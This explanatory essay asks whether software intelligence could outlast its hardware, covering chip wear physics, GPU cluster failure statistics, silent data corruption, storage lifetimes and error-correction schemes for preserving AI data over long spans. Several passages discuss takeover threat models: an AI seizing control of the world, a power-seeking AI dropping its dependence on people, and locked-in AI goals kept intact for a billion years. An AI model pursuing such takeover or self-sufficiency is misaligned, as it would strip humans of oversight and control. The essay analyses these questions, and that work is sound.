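# Can software intelligence outlast its hardware? Failure, maintenance and harsh environments

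## Why might software intelligence fail to last?

Software intelligence is an intelligence whose complete state is digital data that one computer can copy to another. The language models behind present-day chatbots are a familiar example. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and the program that uses them can make an identical model, and copies of that copy will be identical too. A person's memories and skills cannot be copied this way and end with the person's brain. In an essay that Afflictor excerpts, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf described and then questioned the common view, based on this difference, that a machine "might live forever and copy itself perfectly".

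A model stored in a file can't answer a question or make a plan until it runs, though. Running it takes chips, a steady supply of electricity, cooling, and repair when a part fails. Techno-Science's *Is AI dependent on humanity for its survival?* points out that neither processors nor a stable power supply occurs in nature, and compares AI on Earth to an astronaut in space, who lives only as long as the life-support equipment works.

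One question is whether this dependence limits how long software intelligence could last. Another is whether it limits dominance. Dominance here means holding most of the power to decide what happens to the Earth and its resources, even if that power doesn't last.

### The argument in premises

Writers who think machines are too fragile to last usually give only part of their reasoning. Assembled from its parts, the argument runs like this:

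1. Software needs hardware.
2. Hardware fails, and environments damage it.
3. Replacing it takes a large industry.
4. That industry depends on people or is itself fragile.
5. Living things repair themselves and reproduce, with no industry at all.
6. Therefore software intelligence will not outlast biological life or permanently dominate it.

The claims that software needs hardware and that hardware fails are hard to dispute. The claim that replacing hardware requires a large industry is also well supported, at least for today's chips. In an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term course of AI, Heninger estimates that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, lasts about five to seven years. Making a replacement takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history. Only a few key organisations carry out each step, the steps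 happen in different parts of the world, and engineers hold much of the know-how in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship. Other organisations have found this work difficult to copy.

The argument's first weak point is its premise that this industry either depends on people or, if run by machines, would be fragile. The industry depends on people now, but that could change, and the claim that a machine-run industry would be fragile is a prediction about something nobody has built. Techno-Science supports the prediction by noting that the robots that run the factories need electronic parts from those same factories, so if everything stopped at once, no machine could start it again. This circular dependence is real, but it isn't fatal in itself. Ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, are made partly of protein, and life has kept that cycle going for billions of years.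 The danger depends on how often something stops the whole cycle at once and whether a working piece remains somewhere to restart it, and the article assumes that none would.

Even if machine industry is fragile and living things repair themselves, life outlasts machines only if the events that stop the machines spare life. A severe solar storm might do that, since it can damage power grids while people on the ground feel nothing. Other disasters would be harder on organisms than on machines. A large impact or eruption could throw up enough dust to block the sun for a few years, and crops need sunlight but nuclear reactors do not. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that a well-prepared AI civilisation could easily survive such an event on energy sources that do not depend on the sun.

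The conclusion also combines lasting with dominating, but an AI could dominate without lasting. It could take control of the world, hold it for ten years and then break down for lack of spare parts. Heninger makes the related point that, in a conflict, making the other side lose is not enough to win, because both sides can lose.

### The vocabulary of failure

Engineers have precise words for the ways in which hardware goes wrong, and the argument is easier to judge with them in hand.

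A bit is the smallest unit of digital data, a 0 or a 1. Hardware stores each bit as a physical state, such as the electric charge in a memory cell or the direction of magnetisation of a tiny patch of a disk. A soft error is a wrong bit in working hardware, and it lasts until the computer writes the correct value again. It can do a good deal of harm before then, since one flipped bit in an eight-bit number can turn a 5 into a 133. Software can correct a soft error if the right value exists elsewhere or if the computer can work it out from extra bits. A hard failure is permanent damage to a component, such as a burnt-out power supply. Software cannot mend this damage, so someone or something must repair or replace the part.

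The failure rate is the probability that a component fails in a given period. If the rate is constant, the mean time to failure is its inverse. A machine with a 5% chance of failing in any year therefore has a mean time to failure of 1/0.05, or 20 years. That figure is an average, so it is a poor guide to when any one machine will fail. Of a thousand such machines that nobody repairs, about 600 would still work after ten years, 77 after fifty, and 6 after a century. Real components also wear out, so their failure rate rises with age and fewer would survive the later decades.

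Redundancy means keeping more copies or parts than a system needs, so that it survives losing some. It is very effective when the copies fail independently. If each of three copies of a file has a 1 in 100 chance of being lost this year, the chance of losing all three is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million.

That calculation no longer holds if one cause can destroy all three copies, which engineers call a common-mode failure. If the copies sit in one building that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, the risk of losing everything is about 1 in 1,000, and it would be the same with a hundred copies in the building. The shared cause can also come from inside the system, such as a fault in the program meant to detect and replace failed copies. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, expect common-mode risks to dominate in practice and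 see no further advantage in adding copies beyond a certain point.

### Four things that can survive

The question "Will software intelligence last?" has at least four meanings, because it can be about one machine, stored data, a running mind or a whole population of machines.

A single machine, such as a server, lasts until it has a hard failure that nobody repairs. This is the least important kind of survival for software intelligence, because another server with the same data can take over, whereas an animal's survival depends entirely on its one body.

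Stored data lasts as long as one correct and readable copy exists. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, describes two ways of losing it: the storage medium can perish, or the records can survive but no longer hold what their owners put there. Since no ideal medium exists, the article recommends keeping several copies in places that the same disaster is unlikely to reach, and auditing them often. Even perfect data can outlive every device able to use it. A model's file doesn't include the chip needed to run it, whereas a seed in a vault contains both its genes and the cellular machinery that reads them, along with a supply of food to start on.

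A running mind here means a computation in progress, including its current memories and whatever it is working on, whether or not it is conscious. A power cut stops it at once but doesn't necessarily destroy it, because if the computer saved its state beforehand, another computer can load that state years later and continue. A running mind can also be lost even when every chip works. Error correction ensures that computers store data and execute programs correctly, but, as *AGI and Lock-in* notes, it doesn't protect against unwelcome changes that result from correct processing. For example, an AI that keeps learning about the world might drift from its original goals while the original file remains intact in an archive.

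A machine population is the whole stock of computers and robots. Like a species, it can outlast its individual members, and it can continue indefinitely as long as new machines arrive at least as fast as old ones break. A thousand machines with a 5% yearly failure rate need about fifty replacements a year to maintain their number. Without any replacements, the last of them will almost certainly have failed within two centuries.

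Individual servers, archives and minds all depend on the machine population. While it persists, it can replace a broken server, recopy an ageing archive and restart a mind that stopped. Once it stops renewing itself, everything else lasts only as long as the remaining hardware. The argument from fragility is therefore mainly about the machine population, while the encouraging mathematics of copying is mainly about stored data. Much of the disagreement over how long AI could last comes from failing to distinguish the two.

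### Three conclusions, from weak to strong

People also draw conclusions of very different strength from the same facts about hardware.

The most modest argument is that today's AI would stop without people. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, lists what machines would first have to take over, including mining, global shipping, the trade in precious metals, the logistics in between, and the building and upkeep of power plants, chip factories, data centres and internet cables. Nobody has automated that whole chain. The conclusion is well supported for today's AI, but it could change as automation advances. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay accepted that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many.

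A bolder conclusion is that no AI can ever be "pure" software. To continue without people, an AI would need robots and factories, because a program cannot by itself dig up copper or replace a failed transformer. The term "self-sufficient AI" refers to AI systems together with the machines and industry that would let them survive and multiply with no humans alive. The conclusion that AI needs this physical support seems right, and no advance in programming will change it. But it doesn't limit how long AI could last. Bacteria cannot exist as pure genetic information either, and they have been around for billions of years because they keep building new bodies.

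The boldest conclusion is that biological life will outlast machines. This goes beyond a claim about what AI needs, because it compares how long the two will survive, across the entire future.

AI's dependence on people today is weak evidence that life on Earth will outlast it. An infant left without adults would die within days, yet most infants outlive their parents. AI might follow a similar course. In 2026, every data centre would shut down without human crews. By 2150, robots run the mines, power stations and chip plants, and they later build the same industry away from the Earth. In a few billion years, the expanding Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and the machines elsewhere keep running. In this story, AI needs people at first and always needs factories, but it still outlasts life on Earth.

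Microbes deep in the Earth's crust might well outlast every computer, but that would not help humans. Anyone who takes comfort from the durability of life should therefore specify whether they mean bacteria, people or something in between.

### Who has argued what

Richards and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot maintain themselves without human inputs, and that a superintelligent AI would presumably see this and want to preserve humanity. Heninger argues that an AI that killed everyone in something like the present economy would probably doom itself too. James Lovelock, who originated the Gaia hypothesis that life helps keep the Earth habitable, wrote in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020) that electronic beings would need the organic world to keep the planet cool. In *Is Biology Best?* (Scientific American), Scharf asks whether only things built the way biology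 builds them can robustly replicate and repair themselves.

None of the four concludes that machines will in fact fail before people do. Richards and colleagues write that AI depends on people "for now". Heninger allows that an AI might learn to run its own supply chain, but thinks it would have to test those skills first, where people could notice. Lovelock wrote that organic life would be needed "initially at least", and he expected electronic beings to succeed humans as the Earth's leading intelligence. Scharf poses his idea as a question, and in The Daily Beast's *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?* he also wonders whether biological intelligence is "a fleeting thing". Techno-Science comes closer than any of them, claiming that a machine civilisation would never be entirely safe from total failure and that people could rebuild after one, but it doesn't say that the machines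 will fail first either.

However, Sandberg and Armstrong prove that an entity has some chance of surviving forever if the number of its independent backup copies grows even very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions built on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

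Both results depend on conditions that matter to the fragility argument. Sandberg and Armstrong assume that a surviving copy quickly replaces each lost one, but their model does not cover where the new hardware comes from. They also say that making the copies' fates independent is very hard in practice. *AGI and Lock-in* starts from AI that can already do all human work, under an institution with unchallenged economic and military power. Such an AI would no longer have the dependence that Richards and Heninger describe. Both sides could therefore be right, with Richards and Heninger describing AI as it is now and the other two papers describing AI that has learned to run its own industry.

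## How does computing hardware fail?

A machine population continues only while new machines arrive at least as fast as old ones break. Chips have no moving parts, but they still wear out because a working chip carries large currents through very thin wires, holds strong electric fields across even thinner insulation, and repeatedly heats up and cools down.

### The physics of wear

The wires inside a chip are metal lines, some only tens of nanometres wide. Electrons moving through such a line knock against its atoms, and over the years the atoms drift along with the current of electrons. Engineers call this electromigration. It leaves gaps that can cut the line, and pile-ups that can touch the next line and cause a short circuit. In 1969 the engineer James Black published a formula for how long a line lasts:

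mean time to failure = A × J⁻ⁿ × e^(Eₐ/kT)

J is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area. T is the temperature in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Eₐ, the activation energy, is roughly the energy an atom needs to jump out of its place. Engineers find A and n by experiment, and n is usually between 1 and 2. If n is 2, doubling the current density cuts the wire's life to a quarter.

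Transistors wear out differently, as the insulation inside them degrades. The voltage on a transistor's gate switches the current in another part of it, and an insulating layer no more than a few nanometres thick separates the two. The electric field slowly creates defects at random places in this layer. Once enough of them form a path across it, current leaks through and the transistor stops switching properly. Well before that, trapped charge can slow the transistor, so an ageing chip may start making errors at a speed where it used to work correctly.

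Changes in temperature damage solder more than heat itself does. A circuit board expands about five times as much as silicon for each degree of warming, so every warm-up strains the solder joints between them, and after enough cycles the joints crack. AI training is hard on these joints. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its largest Llama 3 model, describes tens of thousands of GPUs raising or lowering their power at the same moment, which changed the data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. The chips' temperature would have changed too. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, links one serious fault, in which the server can no longer reach a GPU, to loose connections and to contacts that fail after repeated heating and cooling.

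Corrosion needs moisture or polluted air. Sulphur compounds attack copper and silver contacts, and damp dust can let metal threads grow from one conductor to another. The remaining parts wear out like ordinary machinery. Bearings in fans and pumps lose their lubricant, seals leak, and many power supplies contain capacitors filled with a liquid that gradually dries out. These parts are much simpler than a GPU, but a GPU has to shut down almost immediately if its cooling fails.

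### Heat and ageing

The exponential term in Black's equation comes from a more general law. The chemist Svante Arrhenius found in the 1880s that the rate of many chemical reactions is proportional to e^(−Eₐ/kT). Several kinds of chip wear follow the same law. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a common value in chip testing, a chip at 85°C ages nearly twice as fast as one at 75°C and about eight times as fast as one at 55°C.

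Manufacturers use this formula to test for decades of wear in a few weeks. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours in an oven at 125°C do as much damage as about 78,000 hours at 55°C, or nearly nine years. If the true value is 0.5 electronvolts, the same test represents only two and a half years. Many of the long lifetimes that companies quote for hardware are extrapolations like this, and they are wrong if another process, with a different activation energy, matters more at ordinary temperatures.

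### Early, random and late failures

Engineers often draw the failure rate of a product over its life as a curve shaped like a bathtub. The rate starts high because some units leave the factory with defects. It then drops to a low, fairly flat level, where failures are more or less random, and rises again as the surviving units wear out.

Early failures show up clearly in AI hardware. On Delta, more than 38,000 of the recorded errors were memory faults that the hardware had failed to contain, and Cui and colleagues traced 99% of them to a single GPU, mostly during the testing phase. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of language models on a cluster where the team expected more faulty GPUs because it was brand new. Factory tests miss some defective chips, and a Google paper, whose abstract appears in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Severity Of Test Escapes And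 SDCs Caused By Them (Google)*, puts the number missed at ten or more times the industry's target.

Evidence about the late failures is much scarcer, because data centres seldom keep AI chips long enough for them to occur. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives about three years as the typical time from delivery to removal.

### What happens in large clusters

If N parts fail independently, and a system stops whenever any one of them fails, the system fails N times as often as a single part. Suppose each network link in a cluster has a mean life of five years, or about 43,800 hours. With 100,000 links, the mean time to the first failure is 43,800/100,000 hours, or about 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate of this kind for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

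Training a large model is close to this worst case, because the GPUs usually work in lockstep, so one failure halts them all. During 54 days of training on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, a model launched in 2022, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Around 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Training still made progress more than 90% of the time and needed significant human intervention only three times.

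*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months on two other Meta clusters, with 16,000 and 8,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for a mean of 47.7 days before failing, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs for 7.9 hours. The mean time was about 145 times shorter with 128 times as many GPUs, which fits the rule well. The absolute failure rate is less certain. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days, with eight GPUs to a server, and at that rate a job on 1,024 GPUs should run for about 29 hours, not 7.9. The rate also varied between around 2.5 and 17.5 over the year, partly because of a driver bug and a handful of servers with bad network links.

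Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report more recent data in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. A Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them from hardware. GPU memory was the largest single cause, at 22.9%, while cooling accounted for only 0.3%. For 100,000 GPUs, they report one failure every 18 minutes, but they describe this figure as an estimate in one passage and as production data in another. Scaling up the smaller job's rate in proportion to the number of GPUs would give one interruption about every 50 minutes, if each server holds eight GPUs, so the larger cluster seems to fail more often than its size alone would predict.

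*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the newest hardware and records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 B200s, the generation after the H100. These studies report results in different units, so the last column of the table converts them to events per 100 GPU-years, where one GPU-year is one GPU running for a year.

| Source | GPUs | Period | Events reported | Events per 100 GPU-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
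| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | up to 16,384 | 54 days | 419 interruptions | 17 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | 16,000 | 11 months | 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days | 30 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, smaller cluster | 8,000 | 11 months | 2.34 failures per 1,000 server-days | 11 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | about ten weeks (inferred from the counts) | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days | 11 |
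| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 55 days | 17 failures | 22 |

The rates are fairly close, given how differently people count failures. They don't show that newer chips are less reliable, because the B200 rate is based on only 17 events, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 13 to 36. Some older training runs were interrupted much more often. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites over 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 A100s when Meta trained its OPT model, which is more than 100 per 100 GPU-years.

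In the later version of *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) compared two generations of GPU on Delta, 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100s, mostly because the H100 has more memory (96 gigabytes against 40). That is still only about one error per GPU in ten years of running, and the H100's other critical components did better than the A100's. Because the H100s were new, some of their errors may belong to the early part of the bathtub curve.

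Most interruptions end with a restart, so none of these figures measures how often chips fail permanently. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that only 41% of repair tickets from a ByteDance cluster with over 1,000 GPUs concerned hardware, while 46% concerned software and 13% the building or its environment. But *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. The share of AI hardware that breaks permanently each year could therefore be anything from about 1% to several tens of per cent, depending on the site and on what counts as broken.

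A cluster that stops every 18 minutes loses only one server out of thousands each time. The whole cluster stops because the job is designed to make every GPU wait for every other. When Salpekar and colleagues split the job into groups that could carry on without a failed member, the share of time spent on useful training rose from 44% to 80%, even though the hardware failed as often as before.

### Errors that nobody notices

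Silent data corruption is a wrong result that the hardware does not report as an error. Server memory usually stores extra bits for detecting errors, but processors mostly do not check their own arithmetic. A core (one of the several processors on a chip) with one slightly weak transistor may give wrong answers only for certain inputs or at certain temperatures.

In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) described such cores in Google's data centres and called them "mercurial". They found a few per several thousand machines and suspected small manufacturing defects. Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* recounts one of Hochschild's cases, in which a core encrypted files wrongly, so that only the same core could decrypt them. The files looked safe until someone noticed the error.

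Meta found the same problem when it traced missing rows in a database to a processor that miscalculated (*Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale*, 2021). Meta (2022) compared quick tests that run alongside normal work with slower tests that run when opportunities arise. In 15 days, the quick tests found 70% of the faults that the slower tests could take six months to find, but only the slower tests found the other 30%. Meta (2025) reports that silent corruption affects about one device in a thousand, compared with a historical rate of one in a million for soft errors.

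Silent corruption now occurs regularly in large training runs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to it during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and a Google estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. These figures include only detected events. On the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Automation handled most other faults, but people often had to investigate these errors by hand, which took from several hours to several days.

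The damage from silent data corruption varies. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, stayed about the same on faulty machines, while the weights drifted away from those that healthy machines produced. The resulting model might work perfectly well even though its weights are not the intended ones. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found effects ranging from brief jumps in the loss to lasting changes in the weights. They repaired most of the harm by repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious.

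The damage an error does also depends on where it occurs. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into two small models. They found that, while a model was processing its input, lasting damage came mainly from errors in the calculations that determine which parts of the text to relate to each other. Protecting the vulnerable calculations increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%. Both papers used models of 1.3 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

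For an AI that had to maintain its own hardware, silent corruption would be worse than a similar number of dead chips, which are easy to find and replace. A chip that makes one error in a billion operations can damage the weights before it is found, and every later backup will then include the damage. Running each calculation on three machines and taking the majority answer would catch most such errors, but it would triple the computation.

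### How long does an AI chip last?

People who argue about how long AI chips last often mean different things by "lifetime". A chip's physical lifetime ends when it no longer works. Its economic lifetime ends when it costs more to keep than to replace, which can happen while the chip still works perfectly.

The big cloud companies mostly spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. The investor Michael Burry objected in 2025 that this was too long for chips with a product cycle of two to three years. His objection is about economics, since a chip that loses value when a faster one comes out can still work.

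Cao and colleagues have the best evidence of how far apart the two lifetimes can be. They built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU they date to 2018, and ran it for a year. It had 58 incidents. Resets cleared 50 of them, and the other eight required new parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. The price of a V100 had by then fallen from $10,000 at launch to about $60. The team had stress-tested the GPUs first and thrown out the weak ones, so the sample makes old hardware look more reliable than it is. But it still shows that many chips work years after data centres discard them.

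Their cost figures also explain why data centres discard the old V100s. For a language model with 70 billion parameters, at American electricity prices, the V100s cost $0.20 per million tokens to run (a token is a short piece of text). An H100 system costs less than half as much, even including its purchase price spread over three years, so the V100s aren't worth using for that job even if they are free. For a model with 8 billion parameters, however, the V100s are several times cheaper overall.

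If a civilisation could no longer make chips, the survival of its software would depend on the hardware's physical lifetime, not its resale value. There is less data on physical lifetime. A low failure rate in the middle of the bathtub curve gives little information about when wear-out begins, so losing one GPU in 128 GPU-years doesn't imply a mean life of over a century. Similarly, roughly one 30-year-old in a thousand dies each year in rich countries, but the average lifespan is not a thousand years, because death rates rise with age. Heninger's estimate of five to seven years for a GPU may well be too short for chips that run gently and too long for those that run at full load, but there isn't enough published data to tell.

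### How long does stored data last?

Storage can outlast processors by a wide margin, though most of the impressive figures are extrapolations.

| Medium | Typical figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flash drive without power | 1 year at 30°C for a consumer drive, 3 months at 40°C for a data-centre drive, once worn out by writing | Minimum in an industry standard, which makers check with short, hot tests |
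| Hard disk | 1–2% of running drives fail each year | Measured in large fleets, mostly on drives under ten years old |
| Magnetic tape | Up to 30 years in cool, dry storage | Makers' extrapolation |
| Glass | Over 10,000 years | Extrapolation from heating experiments |

The charge in a flash memory cell slowly leaks away, and it leaks faster as the memory wears. The figures in the table are for drives at the end of their rated life. A new drive holds its data much longer, often around ten years by its maker's estimate.

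Designers of hard disks aim for magnetised patches that keep their direction for at least ten years, but the mechanism around them often fails first. Manufacturers' reliability figures for the mechanism tend to be optimistic. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites field studies of disks and memory that found failure rates substantially above the specifications.

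Tape has no motor or electronics of its own to wear out, but its magnetic coating can decay. Some tapes from the 1970s and 1980s became sticky and unreadable within a couple of decades because the binder in the coating absorbed moisture. The main modern format, LTO, went on sale in 2000, so no LTO cartridge is 30 years old yet.

In glass storage, a laser writes tiny marks inside a solid plate, where air and water cannot reach them. Microsoft gives a lifetime of 10,000 years for its Project Silica, and researchers at the University of Southampton have claimed billions of years for a similar method. Both figures are extrapolated from tests on heated glass using the Arrhenius law, and the oldest recordings are less than twenty years old. The claims are broadly plausible because glass is very stable, but reading the plates requires a special microscope and a computer, and neither will last 10,000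 years.

### A stock of chips with no replacements

Suppose a million AI chips are running and nobody makes any more. If the failure rate is constant and the mean life is six years, the fraction still working after t years is e^(−t/6). After 10 years this is e^(−1.67), or about 19%. After 30 years it is e^(−5), or about 0.7%, which leaves about 6,700 chips. The last one would probably fail after 80 or 90 years.

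Real chips wear out, so they would not follow this curve. Engineers often model wear-out with the Weibull distribution, in which the fraction surviving to time t is e^(−(t/η)^β). The constant η sets the time scale, and β sets how the failure rate changes with age. The rate is constant when β is 1 and rises when β is above 1. If β is 3 and the mean life is still six years, η is about 6.7 years. After 3 years 91% of the chips still work, compared with 61% under the constant rate. After 10 years only 4% do, and after 30 years none do. For the same mean life, wear-out therefore means that fewer chips fail early and almost none last several times the mean.

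Both curves describe chips in continuous use. A spare chip in a sealed, dry package carries no current, so electromigration stops, and it has no voltage across its insulation and goes through no heating cycles. If storage stopped ageing completely, the same million chips could last much longer. Keeping 100,000 of them running, at a mean life of six years, uses up about 16,700 spares a year, so the other 900,000 would last about 54 years.

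Running the active chips more slowly could also make them last longer. By Black's equation, halving the current density and lowering the temperature from 85°C to 55°C would slow electromigration about 32-fold, though it would slow some other kinds of failure much less.

Some parts still age in storage. Over decades, moisture gets through plastic packaging, liquid-filled capacitors dry out, and seals harden. Most circuit boards also keep their start-up program in flash memory that makers typically rate for about 20 years. After half a century in storage, a server with a perfect processor could fail to start because that program had faded. Restoring it would require a saved copy and a working machine to write it back.

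## Can copies and error correction outlast hardware failure?

Restoring a faded start-up program takes a correct copy and a machine that writes it back without mistakes. But copies also decay and machines make mistakes, so it isn't obvious that more of both will help. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could give reliable answers when any of its parts might fail at any moment. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts that he guessed it must be possible, because animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy components.

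### Reliable answers from unreliable parts

Von Neumann's solution relies on majority votes. A majority gate is a component that takes three inputs and outputs the value, 0 or 1, that at least two of them share. If each input is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.03% when p is 1%.

The gate itself can also fail. If it outputs the wrong value with probability ε, the chance of a wrong output becomes:

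p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

Suppose ε is 1% and 10% of the incoming signals are wrong. After one round of voting 3.7% are wrong, after two rounds 1.4%, and after many rounds 1.03%. The error rate then stays there however long the computation runs. Voting works only if ε is below 1/6. Above that, the gates introduce errors faster than the votes remove them, and the signal eventually carries no information.

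A single output wire would still be wrong at least as often as the gate that feeds it. Von Neumann therefore replaced every wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit, and every gate with a row of gates working in parallel. Between operations, the circuit shuffles the wires at random and passes their signals through majority gates, which reduces the share of wires carrying the wrong bit. The bundle gives the right answer as long as most of its wires carry the right bit.

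The chance that most of a bundle is wrong falls exponentially with its width. If the width is k, the chance is roughly e^(−ck), where c depends on how reliable the gates are. A computation with w operations has w opportunities to fail, so its total risk is at most about w × e^(−ck). To keep this risk down to a target δ, the bundle needs a width of:

k = ln(w/δ)/c

Each operation then takes on the order of log w gates, so the whole computation takes on the order of w log w. With a target of 1%, going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion makes the bundles less than twice as wide. Von Neumann argued for this logarithmic factor, and *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) credits Dobrushin and Ortyukov with making the argument rigorous.

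The initial redundancy can be high. *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009) cites a comparison in which devices that fail 1% of the time need about a thousandfold redundancy. Random shuffling also needs wires that run across the whole bundle. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) describes an alternative in which each cell of a grid reads only its neighbours. The number of times it repeats each symbol is on the order of the square of a logarithm, which is more than in von Neumann's scheme but still grows slowly. Ordinary chips make errors so seldom that engineers rarely need either method.

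The w log w result assumes that the data are digital, since continuous values would seldom match exactly enough to vote on. It also assumes that gates fail independently, that their error rate stays below the threshold, and that every operation has a fresh chance of success. But a burnt-out gate fails every time, so in a real machine dead gates would accumulate until they outnumbered the working ones in some bundle. The method can therefore handle soft errors indefinitely, but hard failures only if something keeps replacing the dead parts.

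### Codes and rewriting

Complete copies are a wasteful way to protect stored data. A computer can instead arrange 64 bits in a grid of eight rows and eight columns, and store one check bit for each row and column that records whether its number of 1s is odd or even. If a data bit flips, one row and one column no longer match their check bits, and the flipped bit lies where they cross. These 16 check bits can correct any single error and add 25% to the storage, compared with 200% for keeping three full copies.

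Better codes need less extra storage. Server memory typically uses 8 check bits for every 64 data bits. Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, published in 1948, gives the minimum extra storage needed for reliable recovery. If each stored bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a long enough file needs only about 9% extra storage to make the chance of an unrecoverable error arbitrarily small. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on this theorem for stored data and notes that the best present codes come close to the limit.

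Efficient codes are harder to use during computation because they spread each piece of information over many stored bits. Krishna and Zémor (2025), in *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits*, prove that no family of linear codes, the most widely used class, can keep its storage overhead fixed, tolerate an ever larger number of errors, and still let a circuit operate on chosen pairs of encoded bits in a fixed number of steps. The proof assumes that an adversary chooses which bits to erase, which is harsher than random failure, but it still suggests that reliable computation will continue to require more overhead than reliable storage.

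An error-correcting code can correct only so many errors at once, so the computer has to remove them before too many accumulate. Gács (1986) states the general principle that information held anywhere during a computation decays, and the machine must actively maintain it. Storage systems do this through scrubbing, in which the computer reads the data at intervals, corrects any errors and writes the corrected values back.

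### A petabyte for a billion years

*AGI and Lock-in* claims that error correction could preserve an AI's values without a single mistake for millions or even billions of years. It supports this with a calculation by one of its authors for a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits). The calculation starts from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. At that rate, each bit would flip five or six times in a billion years, turning unprotected data into random noise.

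Now suppose the system stores several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. With three copies, the majority goes wrong only if two flip on the same day. The probability of that is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 × 10⁻²², but a petabyte has so many bits that about two million of them would still be lost in a billion years. With five copies, three must flip on the same day:

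10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³² per bit per day

A billion years has about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days. Multiplying the daily risk per bit by the number of days and the number of bits gives a total risk of about 0.0001, so the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of staying intact. The daily reset is essential because five copies left alone for a billion years would each be random by the end, and a vote among them could not recover the data.

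The system needs separate protection against accidents that destroy a whole site. The calculation assumes that each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, or about once in three years, and that the system replaces a lost copy within a day. With five sites, the probability that all fail on the same day is 10⁻¹⁵, so the chance that at least one is working at all times for a billion years is about 99.96%. Five sites, each with five copies of every bit, need 25 times the original storage.

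A good error-correcting code would need much less storage. One standard design adds 21 check bits to every 64 data bits and can correct any three flips among them. With daily correction, the chance of losing any data in a billion years would be about five in a trillion, far lower than with five full copies. The check bits add only a third to the storage, so the total across five sites would fall from 25 times the size of the data to less than seven times. Even 25 times might be acceptable if an AI protected only its goals and most important files this way.

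All of this assumes the storage system keeps running. Something has to supply power for a billion years, replace worn-out drives and rebuild lost sites within a day, and the errors have to be independent. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt a well-resourced institution that stored its data and AI systems this way. Formation Research accepts this conclusion but sees that durability as a danger, and proposes deliberately adding errors to the AI.

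### Could the copies last forever?

Five sites that are likely to last a billion years would have only about a 3% chance of lasting ten trillion. With any fixed number of copies, there is some chance each year of losing them all, and given endless time that will happen. Sandberg and Armstrong avoid this by letting the number of copies grow.

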